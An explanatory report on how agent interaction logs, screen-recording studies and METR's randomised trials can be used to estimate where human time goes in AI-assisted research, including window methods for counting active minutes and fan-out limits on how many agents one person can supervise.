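# Finding the Remaining Human Bottlenecks in AI-Assisted Research from Interaction Logs

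## How AI-assisted research works and what its logs record

In AI-assisted research, people hand part of the work to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to read and edit files, run commands and start experiments without a person typing each step. At the leading AI companies, agents now write most of the code and run many of the experiments, and people spend more of their day making requests and judging and checking the results. The software that runs an agent keeps an interaction log, a timestamped record of the person's prompts, the agent's replies, its tool calls (the commands it runs and the files it opens) and often the resulting code changes. Researchers have begun to use these logs to estimate where people still spend time.

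Human time matters in AI-assisted research because any step that cannot be sped up limits the speed of the whole process. If a quarter of the work cannot go any faster, the whole can go at most four times faster. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law, and the limiting step is called the bottleneck. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that engineers there now push so much code that human code review has become a new bottleneck.

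Forecasters of fully automated AI research, meaning AI development in which no necessary step requires human labour, need to know which steps still depend on people, but they mostly lack direct evidence. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that experts usually extend a trend in something easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks an agent can finish, and that neither trend shows which parts of a researcher's job remain. Full automation may be close. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

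Other people worry less about speed than about whether humans can still check the work. Oversight is people's ability to understand, check and stop what AI systems do. One part of it is review, in which a person checks AI output before anyone relies on it or merges it into a shared codebase. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect that automation could both strengthen and weaken oversight, since it frees researchers' time for checking but also multiplies the experiments, code and decisions that need a check. Forecasters therefore see slow human review as slowing research down, while for people worried about control it may be the last point at which a person looks at the work.

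### One research task, step by step

The stages of research have changed less than how the work within them is divided. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who described a loop of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and analyzing the result. A bug in the middle of an experiment starts a smaller loop of guessing, testing and checking the result before the experiment can continue. The interviewees said planning was vital but quick, and that engineering and debugging took most of their time. Epoch AI has since split the cycle into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate) and more than sixty tasks, and OpenAI sorts its agents' output by the same phases.

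One example of a small task is finding out why a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, keeps crashing. Anthropic describes a real case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs.

Someone first has to decide that the question deserves attention today. That is easy when tens of thousands of jobs have died, but harder for a single flaky run, because the team could just restart it or work on something else. People still make this choice. At OpenAI, they set the research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write.

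The next step is specification, in which the person tells the agent what they want, including the constraints and what counts as done. In the Anthropic case, an engineer gave Claude only some text and access to the cluster, the pool of machines on which the jobs ran. Such a brief request was probably enough because success was easy to recognise (the jobs would stop crashing). When goals are vaguer, the agent has to guess more, because agents seldom ask questions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected coding sessions from open-source developers and found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

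The agent then writes and runs almost all of the code. In one case, Claude worked through the live jobs, testing one environment setting at a time, until it isolated an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would normally take two to three days.

Agents now write most of the code outside such emergencies too. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before the preview release of Claude Code in February 2025. The figure counts production lines that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remainder includes auto-generated material that no human wrote. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on Anthropic's amended securities filing, reports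 that Claude wrote over 90% of codebase contributions in September 2026. It also puts the volume of code per engineer per day in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 average. When the multiple was 8, a quarter earlier, Anthropic cautioned that it almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

Code is also only part of research. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own estimate from September. Epoch AI uses "leads" for level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, at which the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. If Anthropic means something similar, Claude could write nine tenths of the code and lead about a quarter of the work.

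Once the agent reports back, the person has to interpret the result. They may need to decide whether the flag caused every crash or only the ones Claude tested, and whether the fix hides a second fault. Anthropic lists choosing which results to trust among the things people still do better. If the answer looks wrong, the person makes a correction, which means redirecting the agent or repairing its output after it has gone wrong. Across six months of 2026, OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

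The last step is review. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. When the company ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

### What the log of that task contains

A session is one continuous exchange between a person and an agent. It consists of turns, each made up of one human prompt and everything the agent does before the next prompt. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds, though one in a thousand ran for 55 minutes or longer.

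Claude Code saves each session as a text file. Anthropic's documentation page *Session Management* describes a format in which each line holds one message or event. Pearce's *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* reports that every line has a timestamp, that the file records every tool call and its result (file contents, command output, error messages), and that each of the agent's messages includes a count of tokens, the word fragments that models process. When the agent hands part of a job to a subagent, a helper that it starts itself, the main file keeps a summary with the subagent's running time and number of tool calls. The step-by-step trace goes into a separate file, so anyone who reads only the main file will miss much of what the agents did.

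Claude Code can also send less detailed usage data to an employer's monitoring system. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, this data omits the text of prompts and the details of tool calls by default. A company using the default settings can therefore count prompts but cannot tell whether a prompt contains a specification or a correction.

Public datasets differ in how they define a session and what data they attach to it. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 635,886 sessions on 40,565 popular GitHub code projects, nearly all from one cloud agent, and includes the prompt, the agent's reasoning text and every tool call. It counts each execution of the agent as a session, with an average of about 1.75 per task, so its session counts are not directly comparable with those of datasets that count each continuous exchange as one session. SWE-chat is much smaller, at almost 18,000 sessions, but it links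 them to commits, the saved changes in a project's history. To see which of the agent's lines survived, Baumann and colleagues replay every edit the agent made, in order, and tag each line as already present or new from the agent. They then compare the result with what the developer committed. A session can contribute to several commits or share one with other sessions, and the match was clean enough to use for 47.7% of sessions.

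For the crashing run, an invented morning shows what such a log would and would not hold.

| Time | What happens | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| 8:40–9:00 | On the train, the researcher begins to suspect last week's upgrade | Nothing |
| 9:00–9:30 | A meeting puts the crashes ahead of a planned experiment | Nothing |
| 9:30–9:34 | The researcher writes the request | The text, with the time of sending |
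| 9:34–10:20 | The agent reads error files and tests settings; the researcher turns to another project | Every command and result, with times and token counts |
| 10:20–10:32 | The researcher reads the findings and asks for a second test | A silence of 12 minutes, then a prompt |
| 10:32–10:50 | The agent reproduces the crash and changes the faulty setting | Commands, results and the code change |
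| 10:50–11:10 | The researcher goes through the change with a colleague and commits it | A silence of 20 minutes; the commit sits in the project's history |

Active human time is the number of minutes a person spends working on a task. Here the researcher worked for 86 minutes and the agent ran for 64. The log accounts for the agent's time almost to the second. Of the researcher's 86 minutes, 54 came before the first prompt, and that prompt is the only trace of them. The other 32 appear as two gaps in the log, which would look the same if the researcher had been taking a break.

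Analysts therefore have to infer the human side of the work. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this from the messages people typed in 5,305 transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff. When a user has one agent start another, the first agent's instructions can look just like a person's in the file, although a spot check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes.

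### What the log leaves out

Human thinking is the most obvious thing missing from the logs. In *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code*, Willison describes having an idea on a walk and turning it into working, tested code with a couple of prompts from his phone. The log records the prompts but not how he came up with the idea. As agents need less instruction, a larger share of the human contribution may go unrecorded in this way.

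The logs also omit most conversation and reading. Six of the eight people Owen interviewed stressed communication with colleagues, and seven mentioned studying other people's work. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge similar gaps in their own measures. They measure human effort by counting the characters in prompts, which leaves out the time users spend reading output or planning what to ask, and their session times exclude any coding before or after the session.

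Logs also leave out work done without an agent or with a different one. The METR transcripts come only from Claude Code and exclude chat tools and other coding agents. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours with Claude Code at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings at the usual speed. At the usual speed, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the meetings four, so the researcher does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a speedup of 2.5 times. The log covers only the coding and would suggest a speedup of four times.

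SWE-chat omits sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent produced, because the logging tool stores a session only along with committed work. Baumann and colleagues expect this to make agents look more successful than they are.

What the logs cover also changes over time. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. During 2026, attendance fell, one team stopped holding them, and posts to a main internal support channel declined, while technical help became a more common use of coding agents. Agent logs now record help that used to come from colleagues, so a rise in logged troubleshooting may partly reflect existing work that the logs used to miss.

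Chan and colleagues propose to fill some of these gaps with software that classifies the activity on a researcher's screen, with categories for reading papers, meetings, experiment design and the review of AI output. They concede that it would be hard for the software to capture time spent thinking about a problem outside the office. It also would not measure mental effort, which may rise even as the time spent on a task falls.

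## Sorting session time into specifying, reviewing, debugging and waiting

Time in a coding-agent session can go into specifying a task, reviewing the result, debugging it or waiting for a run to finish. Faster hardware shortens the waiting but not the reviewing, and an agent that better infers what its user wants mainly saves time on specifying. To find the bottleneck, an analyst has to classify each minute of the session, and the result depends a good deal on the labelling rules.

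### What each activity covers

Four activities account for most of the time people spend dealing with an agent:

- Specifying includes working out what to ask for and splitting a large job into pieces that an agent can handle, as well as writing the request. It often starts well before any typing.
- Reviewing can mean reading, running or testing the agent's output. It ends when the person has decided whether to rely on it.
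- Debugging is finding the cause of a fault and removing it. If the fault lies in the agent's output, debugging is a form of correction. If it lies in code that a colleague wrote years ago, it is ordinary programming.
- Waiting is time in which the person cannot continue the task until the agent finishes, and does nothing else useful.

Running tests can count as reviewing or debugging. A person who runs them to find out whether a change works is reviewing, until a test fails and they start looking for the reason, which is debugging.

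### Three labelling schemes

The earliest of the main schemes comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which studied code completion in GitHub Copilot. At the time, Copilot suggested code whenever a programmer paused. Its log recorded when a suggestion appeared and whether the programmer accepted it, rejected it or browsed for another, but not what happened between those events. The researchers therefore had 21 programmers do a coding task, which took 12 minutes on average, then watch a recording of their screen and label every stretch between logged events.

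The labels came from CUPS (CodeRec User Programming States), a list of 12 states such as "prompt crafting" and "waiting for suggestion". Self-labelling can capture what a programmer was thinking about during a pause, which an observer would miss, but two programmers may use the same label differently. The 21 participants supplied 3,137 labels. They pressed "I don't know" for another 353 segments, which made up 6.5% of session time, and the researchers excluded these.

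Verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other state. Writing new code took 14%, and waiting took 4.2%. The states that exist only because of Copilot added up to 51.5%, though people varied widely.

In one of the states, "deferring thought for later", a programmer accepts a suggestion without fully checking it and plans to come back. Treating acceptance in the log as the end of review would undercount checking time, because programmers started checking immediately after 53% of these deferrals. Counting that time raised the average verification time for a deferred suggestion from about 3 seconds to 15. Programmers also went on to edit 53% of the suggestions they had deferred, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

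In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a report on METR's trial of AI tools, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) instead paid people who could program to watch screen recordings of developers and note what each was doing, to within about 10 seconds. They used eight broad labels: writing code, testing and debugging, reading or searching for information, using Git (the tool that tracks changes to code) or managing the environment, prompting an AI, waiting for it, reviewing its output, and idling or miscellaneous work. These break down into 27 finer labels.

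*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides human effort by purpose into specification, verification (in effect, review), correction and decomposition (breaking the task into agent-sized pieces). The division is part of a theoretical model that involves no measured time.

The three schemes line up only roughly:

| Activity | Mozannar and colleagues, CUPS | Becker and colleagues, finer labels | Liang |
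|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Prompt crafting | Writing a prompt | Specification; decomposition |
| Reviewing | Verifying a suggestion; deferring thought for later | Reading a generation | Verification |
| Debugging and other correction | Editing the last suggestion; debugging or testing code | Cleaning AI code; running the debugger; replicating a bug | Correction |
| Waiting | Waiting for a suggestion | Waiting on a generation | No category |
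| Away or distracted | Not thinking | Paused; unrelated | No category |
| Programming by hand | Writing new code; editing one's own code | Writing code; reading code | No category |

Testing fits this table least well. If time is labeled by its purpose, a person who runs the agent's code to see whether it works is reviewing it. CUPS and METR's scheme both count this time as testing, so they will tend to understate the time spent on review.

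### Cases that fall between the labels

Suppose an agent finishes a job and the person spends seven minutes reading the diff (the list of changed lines) while starting to think about the next request, then three minutes typing the next prompt. The CUPS rules give each stretch between logged events one label, and any typing in the stretch decides that label, so all ten minutes would be labelled prompt crafting. METR's labellers set the start and end of each stretch themselves, so they would probably record seven minutes of reading and three of prompting. When a developer switches quickly between writing and reading code, METR's labellers choose whichever activity takes more than half the time, and mark reading separately only if it lasts for about 30 seconds.

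The CUPS rule did little harm in 2022 because the labelled segments averaged less than five seconds. In an agent session, where a single gap can last many minutes, it would miss most of the review time. A better rule is to count the time as review until the person has decided whether to accept the output, and as specification or correction after that. People go back and forth, though, and when the moment of decision isn't visible, it seems more honest to report the two activities as one figure.

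Prompts are an unreliable guide too, because people also review by asking questions. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a student working with a coding agent asked it "in what folder have these changes been made?", which is part of checking the work. METR's labellers would put typing that question under prompting, although they also recorded what the developer wanted from the AI in a second column, where "question" was an option. An analyst who treats all prompting time as specification will overstate the time spent specifying.

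Time spent debugging a fault caused by one's own vague request is harder to classify. Another student in the same study complained to the agent that they "did not expect 10 files to be created", each more than a thousand lines long. If the request set no limit on size, the agent did not disobey it. The student still had to get the result cut down, and that time counts as correction because it went into repairing output, even though the cause was a gap in the specification.

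One label cannot record both an activity and its cause, so the analyst needs a second label for the cause. Without it, a team might look for an agent that debugs better when it needs one that asks more questions. The agents in the SWE-chat sessions seldom stopped to ask for clarification, so some of the correction time in such logs is probably specification that people did late. If the agent did what the person asked but the person has since changed their mind, however, the new prompt is specification.

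The last case is when people do something else while they wait. One developer in METR's trial mentioned spending the wait on Twitter. An observer following METR's instructions would label that time "unrelated", the label for activities like watching a video, and so leave it out of the waiting total even though the agent was still running. Under the definition above, that time is waiting, but time spent answering a work email is active human time that belongs to another task.

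The reverse also happens, when the agent has finished and the person is still on their email. None of the three schemes has a label for this, because they describe only what the person is doing. Yet it may be the most useful state to record for bottleneck analysis, because finished work that sits until somebody looks at it is direct evidence that people are the slow step.

### METR's early-2025 trial

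Shares of time cannot show whether AI makes people faster, because that requires a comparison with similar work done without AI. Becker and colleagues made this comparison in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. They paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they knew well, having worked on them for five years on average. The projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

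Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, ideally of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they could not use any generative AI. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long they worked on each.

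To estimate the effect, the researchers fitted this equation:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time the task took. A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for difficulty, and ε is noise. The proportional change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, which was 0.19, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Comparing the average times directly gives 34%, but the tasks in the AI group were by chance slightly harder (an average forecast of 116 minutes, against 106), and the equation adjusts for this.

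The developers had expected the opposite. Before starting, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside economists predicted a cut of 39%, and outside machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers had some sense of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. But they misjudged the overall effect, which is a problem for any study that relies on people's own estimates of time saved.

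Faulty timekeeping does not seem to explain the result. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' own reports and 25% by the length of the recordings. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: developers' over-optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size of the projects, the tools' unreliability (developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations) and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. They warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models. Agents have changed so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date, but this is the only trial described here with minutes labelled by activity in both randomized arms.

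### Where the recorded time went

The labellers annotated 128 recordings totalling 143 hours, or 29% of all the hours in the trial. The researchers then dropped recordings that involved cheating, had more than 10% of their footage broken, or differed in length from the developer's reported time by more than 20%. That left 74 recordings totalling 84 hours.

Comparing shares of time needs care here because the totals differ. A 20% share of an hour is 12 minutes, but 20% of a task that takes 19% longer is more than 14 minutes. Newman (2025) allows for this when reading the researchers' chart in *Not So Fast*, an early commentary on the trial. The table combines Newman's reading with figures from Becker and colleagues.

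| Activity | Time with AI allowed, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Writing code | Less |
| Reading and searching for information | Less |
| Testing and debugging | About the same |
| Git and environment | About the same |
| Prompting an AI | Added |
| Waiting for an AI | Added: about 4% of the total |
| Reviewing and cleaning AI output | Added: about 9% of the total |
| Idle and miscellaneous | Considerably more |

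AI saved these developers some time on writing and searching, but they spent more time than that on prompting, waiting and reviewing. The average recording ran for about 68 minutes, so the 9% spent reviewing and cleaning is roughly six minutes, and the 4% spent waiting is just under three.

Six minutes seems short, given that 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. The figure includes cleaning, which is correction rather than review, and excludes the time developers spent running the AI's code to see whether it worked, which was counted as testing. The true share of review could therefore be above or below 9%.

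The drop from 22.4% in the CUPS study to 9% here also doesn't show that review became less of a burden between 2022 and 2025, because the studies measured different work in different ways. The CUPS participants judged a stream of short suggestions during 12-minute exercises and labelled their own thoughts, while METR's developers did real work in code they knew and strangers labelled what was on the screen. The near match between the waiting figures, 4.2% and 4%, looks like a coincidence, since the CUPS figure comes from brief pauses before a suggestion and the METR figure from an agent working through a request.

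The extra idle time is harder to interpret. Newman suggests that waiting for the AI may cause people to lose their flow. But METR's instructions put "thinking", the label for a developer who seems to be working out what to do next, in the same miscellaneous group as "paused" and "unrelated". If the analysis kept that grouping, some of the apparent idle time was work.

The sample is also skewed towards easy cases. Labellers started with the shorter recordings, and many developers did not record the small changes they made after a colleague's review. Newman reports that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the labelled set. The recordings may therefore be least informative about the sessions in which developers got badly stuck.

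### Why the follow-up trial gave no clear answer

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in a February update but warned that they are an unreliable signal.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
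| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means tasks took less time. Both newer intervals include zero, so these figures alone would not establish a speedup. The larger problem is that some people and tasks are missing from the data.

By late 2025, more developers were refusing to do half their work without AI, even though METR paid them for the time and let them choose the tasks. Those who refused were likely to be the ones who expected the most from AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Some participants also did not finish the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50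 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save one hour on eight of them and nine hours on the other two, for a total of 26 hours out of 100. If the developer keeps the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the trial can show a saving of at most 8 hours out of 80, or 10%. Even with perfect randomisation, that result is far too low for this developer's work as a whole.

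Time had also become harder to record. Some developers started an agent on one task, worked on something unrelated until it finished, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. This is the email problem again, but here it affected the trial's main outcome, not just one label.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It said its estimates were likely a lower bound, but that the data were only very weak evidence for the size of the change. The conclusion rests partly on conversations with participants, and the first trial had shown that participants' own estimates were unreliable.

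METR is therefore changing its methods. Its plans include shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, fixed tasks that developers cannot choose themselves, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last design would stop developers from holding back tasks, but it would probably put off even more of those who dislike working without AI. METR also intends to use more observational data, such as session transcripts, which can be collected without asking anyone to give up their AI tools.

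### What changes when the agent does more

Chen and colleagues compared two degrees of automation, whereas METR's trials compare AI with no AI. In April and May 2025 they recruited 20 participants through university mailing lists, all of whom used GitHub Copilot every week and had never used a coding agent. Each participant worked for 40 minutes with Copilot, which suggested code and answered questions while the person did the rest, and for another 40 with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The tasks were to research and analyse data, add a feature to an existing project, or fix a bug in one. The researchers chose examples that agents had not solved alone.

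Participants got 25% of the tasks right with Copilot and 60% with the agent. On the tasks they got right, they spent an average of 25.1 minutes of their own time with Copilot and half that, 12.5 minutes, with the agent. Including the time the agent spent working, tasks done with the agent took an average of 27.9 minutes, about as long as with Copilot.

The comparison of minutes is less reliable than the comparison of correct answers. It covers only successful attempts, which came from about five people with Copilot and twelve with the agent if each participant contributed one result per tool, as the standard errors suggest. The researchers also measured time differently for the two tools. For Copilot, they counted all the time from start to finish, including any pauses for the AI. For the agent, they counted only the time between its last action before each user message and its first action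 after it.

In the recordings and logs, the AI wrote most of the first version with either tool. With Copilot, people still had to install the right software and run the code themselves, and one reported losing about eight minutes to the set-up. The agent did nearly all of this unasked. It also took over much of the debugging, while people asked it to run the code, explain its changes and fix what was wrong. Most participants pasted in a task description that the researchers had written, so these results include little of the specification work that somebody has to do outside a study.

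Waiting changed the most. The agent was running for about 15 of the session's 27.9 minutes (55%), whereas waiting took 4% of the time in METR's recordings. One participant wrote of "just kind of sitting there". Participants had only one task at a time, so they had little else to do. In ordinary work they could spend those minutes on another project or another agent, and the time would count as active time there.

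Review may also have become harder. More than half of the participants (55%) said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although the difference was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suspect that checking an agent's work takes a larger share of people's time than the 22.4% in the CUPS study, and that most of the 12.5 minutes went into understanding what the agent had done rather than typing. They could not test this because their data records reading the output and writing the next prompt as a single gap between two timestamps.

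## Working out human minutes from timestamps

Analysts usually estimate active human time from the timestamps of typed messages by assuming that someone who sends a message at 10:15 was also working for a few minutes before and after it. The number of minutes is a guess, and changing it can more than triple the total.

### The window method

The calculation takes four steps:

1. Find the messages that a person typed, and set aside tool results, automatic notices and prompts that agents wrote.
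2. Divide the day into windows of equal length and mark every window that contains at least one typed message.
3. Combine all of the person's sessions. If they typed into two sessions during the same window, count that window once.
4. Add up the marked windows.

METR used ten-minute windows in its study of staff transcripts. An invented example can show how much the window length matters. A researcher runs two agents between 9:00 and 12:00. In session A, one agent looks for a bug in data-loading code, and in session B, the other redraws the figures from an old experiment.

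| Message sent | Session | What the researcher did since the previous message | Minutes of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:04 | A | Wrote the request | 4 |
| 9:12 | B | Wrote the request | 8 |
| 9:31 | A | Email until 9:20, then read A's findings | 11 |
| 9:36 | B | Looked at the first figures | 5 |
| 9:52 | A | Coffee until 9:44, then read A's changes in the editor | 8 |
| 10:03 | B | Read B's script | 11 |
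| 10:26 | A | Phone call until 10:14, then read more of A's changes | 12 |
| 10:29 | B | Answered a question from the agent | 3 |
| 11:08 | A | Meeting until 10:59, then read test results | 9 |
| 11:41 | B | Break until 11:20, then checked the new figures | 21 |
| None | A | Reviewed and approved A's change on a code-hosting website until 12:00 | 19 |

The researcher spent 111 minutes on the two tasks. An analyst who has only the ten message times would get one of these totals:

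| Window length | Estimate | Real work included | Other time included | Real work missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 45 | 33 | 12 | 78 |
| 10 minutes | 80 | 58 | 22 | 53 |
| 30 minutes | 150 | 110 | 40 | 1 |

The ten-minute estimate is 31 minutes too low because it misses 53 minutes of work and counts 22 minutes of email, coffee and other interruptions as work. These errors partly cancel, so the estimate is less accurate than the 31-minute difference suggests. Thirty-minute windows include nearly all of the work, but also most of the interruptions.

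If the analyst skips step 3 and counts the two sessions separately, the totals are much worse. They come to 100 minutes with ten-minute windows and 240 minutes, an hour longer than the whole morning, with 30-minute windows. Where the windows are placed also matters a little. Ten-minute windows that begin at five past the hour give 90 minutes, and windows centred on each message, with overlaps merged, give 86.

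METR also estimated how long its heaviest user spent on each session. It divided each window equally among the sessions in which the person had typed, so two active sessions got five minutes each. On the invented morning, this method gives each session 40 minutes, but the true figures are 63 for A and 48 for B.

Another approach is to add up the gaps between events. The analyst picks a threshold c and then either drops every gap longer than c or counts the first c minutes of it. If g is the length of a gap, the two formulas are:

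- Long gaps dropped: the sum of g over all gaps with g ≤ c
- Long gaps capped: the sum of min(g, c) over all gaps

With a 30-minute threshold, the ten messages give 85 minutes if the analyst drops the long gaps and 145 minutes if they cap them. With a 10-minute threshold, the totals are 16 and 76 minutes.

*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) reports both versions for a real log. Alzahrani, a physician and public health researcher, used a long-running AI agent for papers, teaching and administration over 306 days.

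| Threshold | Long gaps dropped | Long gaps capped |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1,679 hours | 2,582 hours |
| 60 minutes | 2,674 hours | 3,364 hours |

Averaged over the 280 days with any activity, the estimates range from 6 to 12 hours a day. Even the lowest doesn't measure human time, because Alzahrani timed every event in the log, including the agent's scheduled jobs, and only about 6% of the events were messages in the user's role. In a subset of these records, raising the threshold from 30 to 45 minutes closed 171 gaps, while raising it from 45 to 60 closed 824. A job that runs about once an hour would produce a jump like that, and if that is the cause, some of the hours counted as active came from scheduled jobs.

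### Errors in both directions

Silent reading makes the estimate too low. The researcher spent 21 minutes checking figures before the 11:41 message, and the ten-minute method misses 20 of them. This kind of attention is common. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and someone who finds nothing to correct sends no message.

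Absence has the opposite effect, because a window can continue after the person has left. The researcher sends a message at 11:08 and then takes a 12-minute break. A ten-minute window ending at 11:10 counts two minutes of that break as work, and a 30-minute window counts all of it.

Screen recordings reduce the first error but not the second. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar project and sorted every moment into one of 14 states. The average share of the session spent monitoring the agent ranged from 11% to 38% across four groups of participants, two of which had only one person. Qiao and colleagues warn that their figures may overstate attention to the agent and understate code reading, because people can leave a pane open while looking elsewhere or read without touching the mouse.

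Automatic screen capture has a similar problem. The software in *Activity Frames* (2026) captures the screen about every 30 seconds when there is no input, and counts the time from each capture to the next, up to 90 seconds. This includes time spent reading without any input, but also time when the person is away and the display is still on.

Machine-written messages inflate the estimate when they look as if a person typed them. METR's heaviest user sometimes ran a loop that repeatedly fed an agent the same prompt file. If an analyst mistook such prompts for typed messages, a loop that sent one every eight minutes would fill every ten-minute window overnight. METR excluded sessions with no active human participation when it calculated this user's minutes per session. Baumann and colleagues likewise filtered apparent bot activity out of SWE-chat before analyzing it.

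Work in another tool also makes the estimate too low, as with the 19 minutes the researcher spent on the code-hosting website. Work with other agents has the same effect. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 91% used at least two agents and 74% used at least three. About a fifth also had another developer check agent-written code, and that person's time would not appear in the log.

The main errors depend on the type of work. When people mostly read and approve, they type little, so the estimate of active human time will probably be too low. That would make AI look more useful than it is, because the time savings factor divides the estimated time without AI by active human time.

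### How many agents one person can keep busy

Unlike human time, agent time limits a person's total output only if they do nothing else useful while the agent runs. If a person starts an agent and just waits 24 minutes for it, a faster agent would let them finish more work in a day. If they spend those 24 minutes on another useful task, a faster agent adds much less to their total output. Speed may still matter for the agent's task itself, such as when thousands of crashed jobs depend on a fix.

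More agents can fill it, up to a point. Suppose each task takes h minutes of human handling, which covers specification, review and correction, and a minutes of agent running time, and that the two don't overlap. One task then takes a + h minutes from start to finish. A person with n sessions has to find n × h minutes of handling in that time, so they can keep up only if

n × h ≤ a + h, or n ≤ (a + h) / h

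If each task takes 6 minutes of human handling and 24 minutes of agent running time, one person can keep at most 30 / 6 = 5 sessions busy. With more sessions, finished work waits for the person, who completes one task every 6 minutes however fast the agents are.

| Handling | Agent running | Sessions that fill the person's time | Tasks per hour, one session | Tasks per hour, at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
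| 6 min | 24 min | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 min | 12 min | 3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 3 min | 24 min | 9 | 2.2 | 20 |

Doubling the agent's speed raises output by two thirds for someone with one session but adds nothing for someone already at the limit. Halving the handling time doubles output for someone at the limit but barely helps someone with one session.

The formula comes from robotics. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the limit "fan-out" and derived it from how long a robot can work while its operator ignores it. They also noted that interaction time is hard to measure, because an observer can't tell whether the operator is concentrating or daydreaming.

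*Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood's 2004 study of simulated search robots, avoided this problem by giving people more robots than they could handle and counting how many were active on average. Dividing a robot's average active time by that number gives an estimate of the handling time. The same method could work on agent logs. If agents run for 24 minutes per task, and four are running on average while the person deals with a fifth, handling takes about 6 minutes. This requires no guess about windows, but it only works if the person is always busy with the agents.

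The simple limit is probably too optimistic because it assumes that agents finish neatly one after another. In a standard queueing model where both times vary randomly around the same averages, five sessions keep the person busy only about 80% of the time and yield eight tasks an hour. More sessions would bring that closer to ten, but some agents would sit idle more often.

Handling time also grows with the number of sessions. Olsen and Wood split it into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, working out what to do next and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots. If each extra session adds half a minute to the handling of every task, four sessions yield about 7.6 tasks an hour, five yield 7.5 and six yield 7.1, so adding a fifth session slightly reduces output.

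Finally, people don't leave agents alone for as long as they could. Olsen and Wood measured how long their robots could run unattended, but in practice users stepped in sooner, either to prevent trouble or because they didn't trust the robot. A developer who watches an agent for its whole run has almost no time for a second one. With the times from Chen and colleagues' trial (12.5 minutes of the person's own time out of 27.9), the formula gives a limit of about 2.2 sessions.

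### What developers do while they wait

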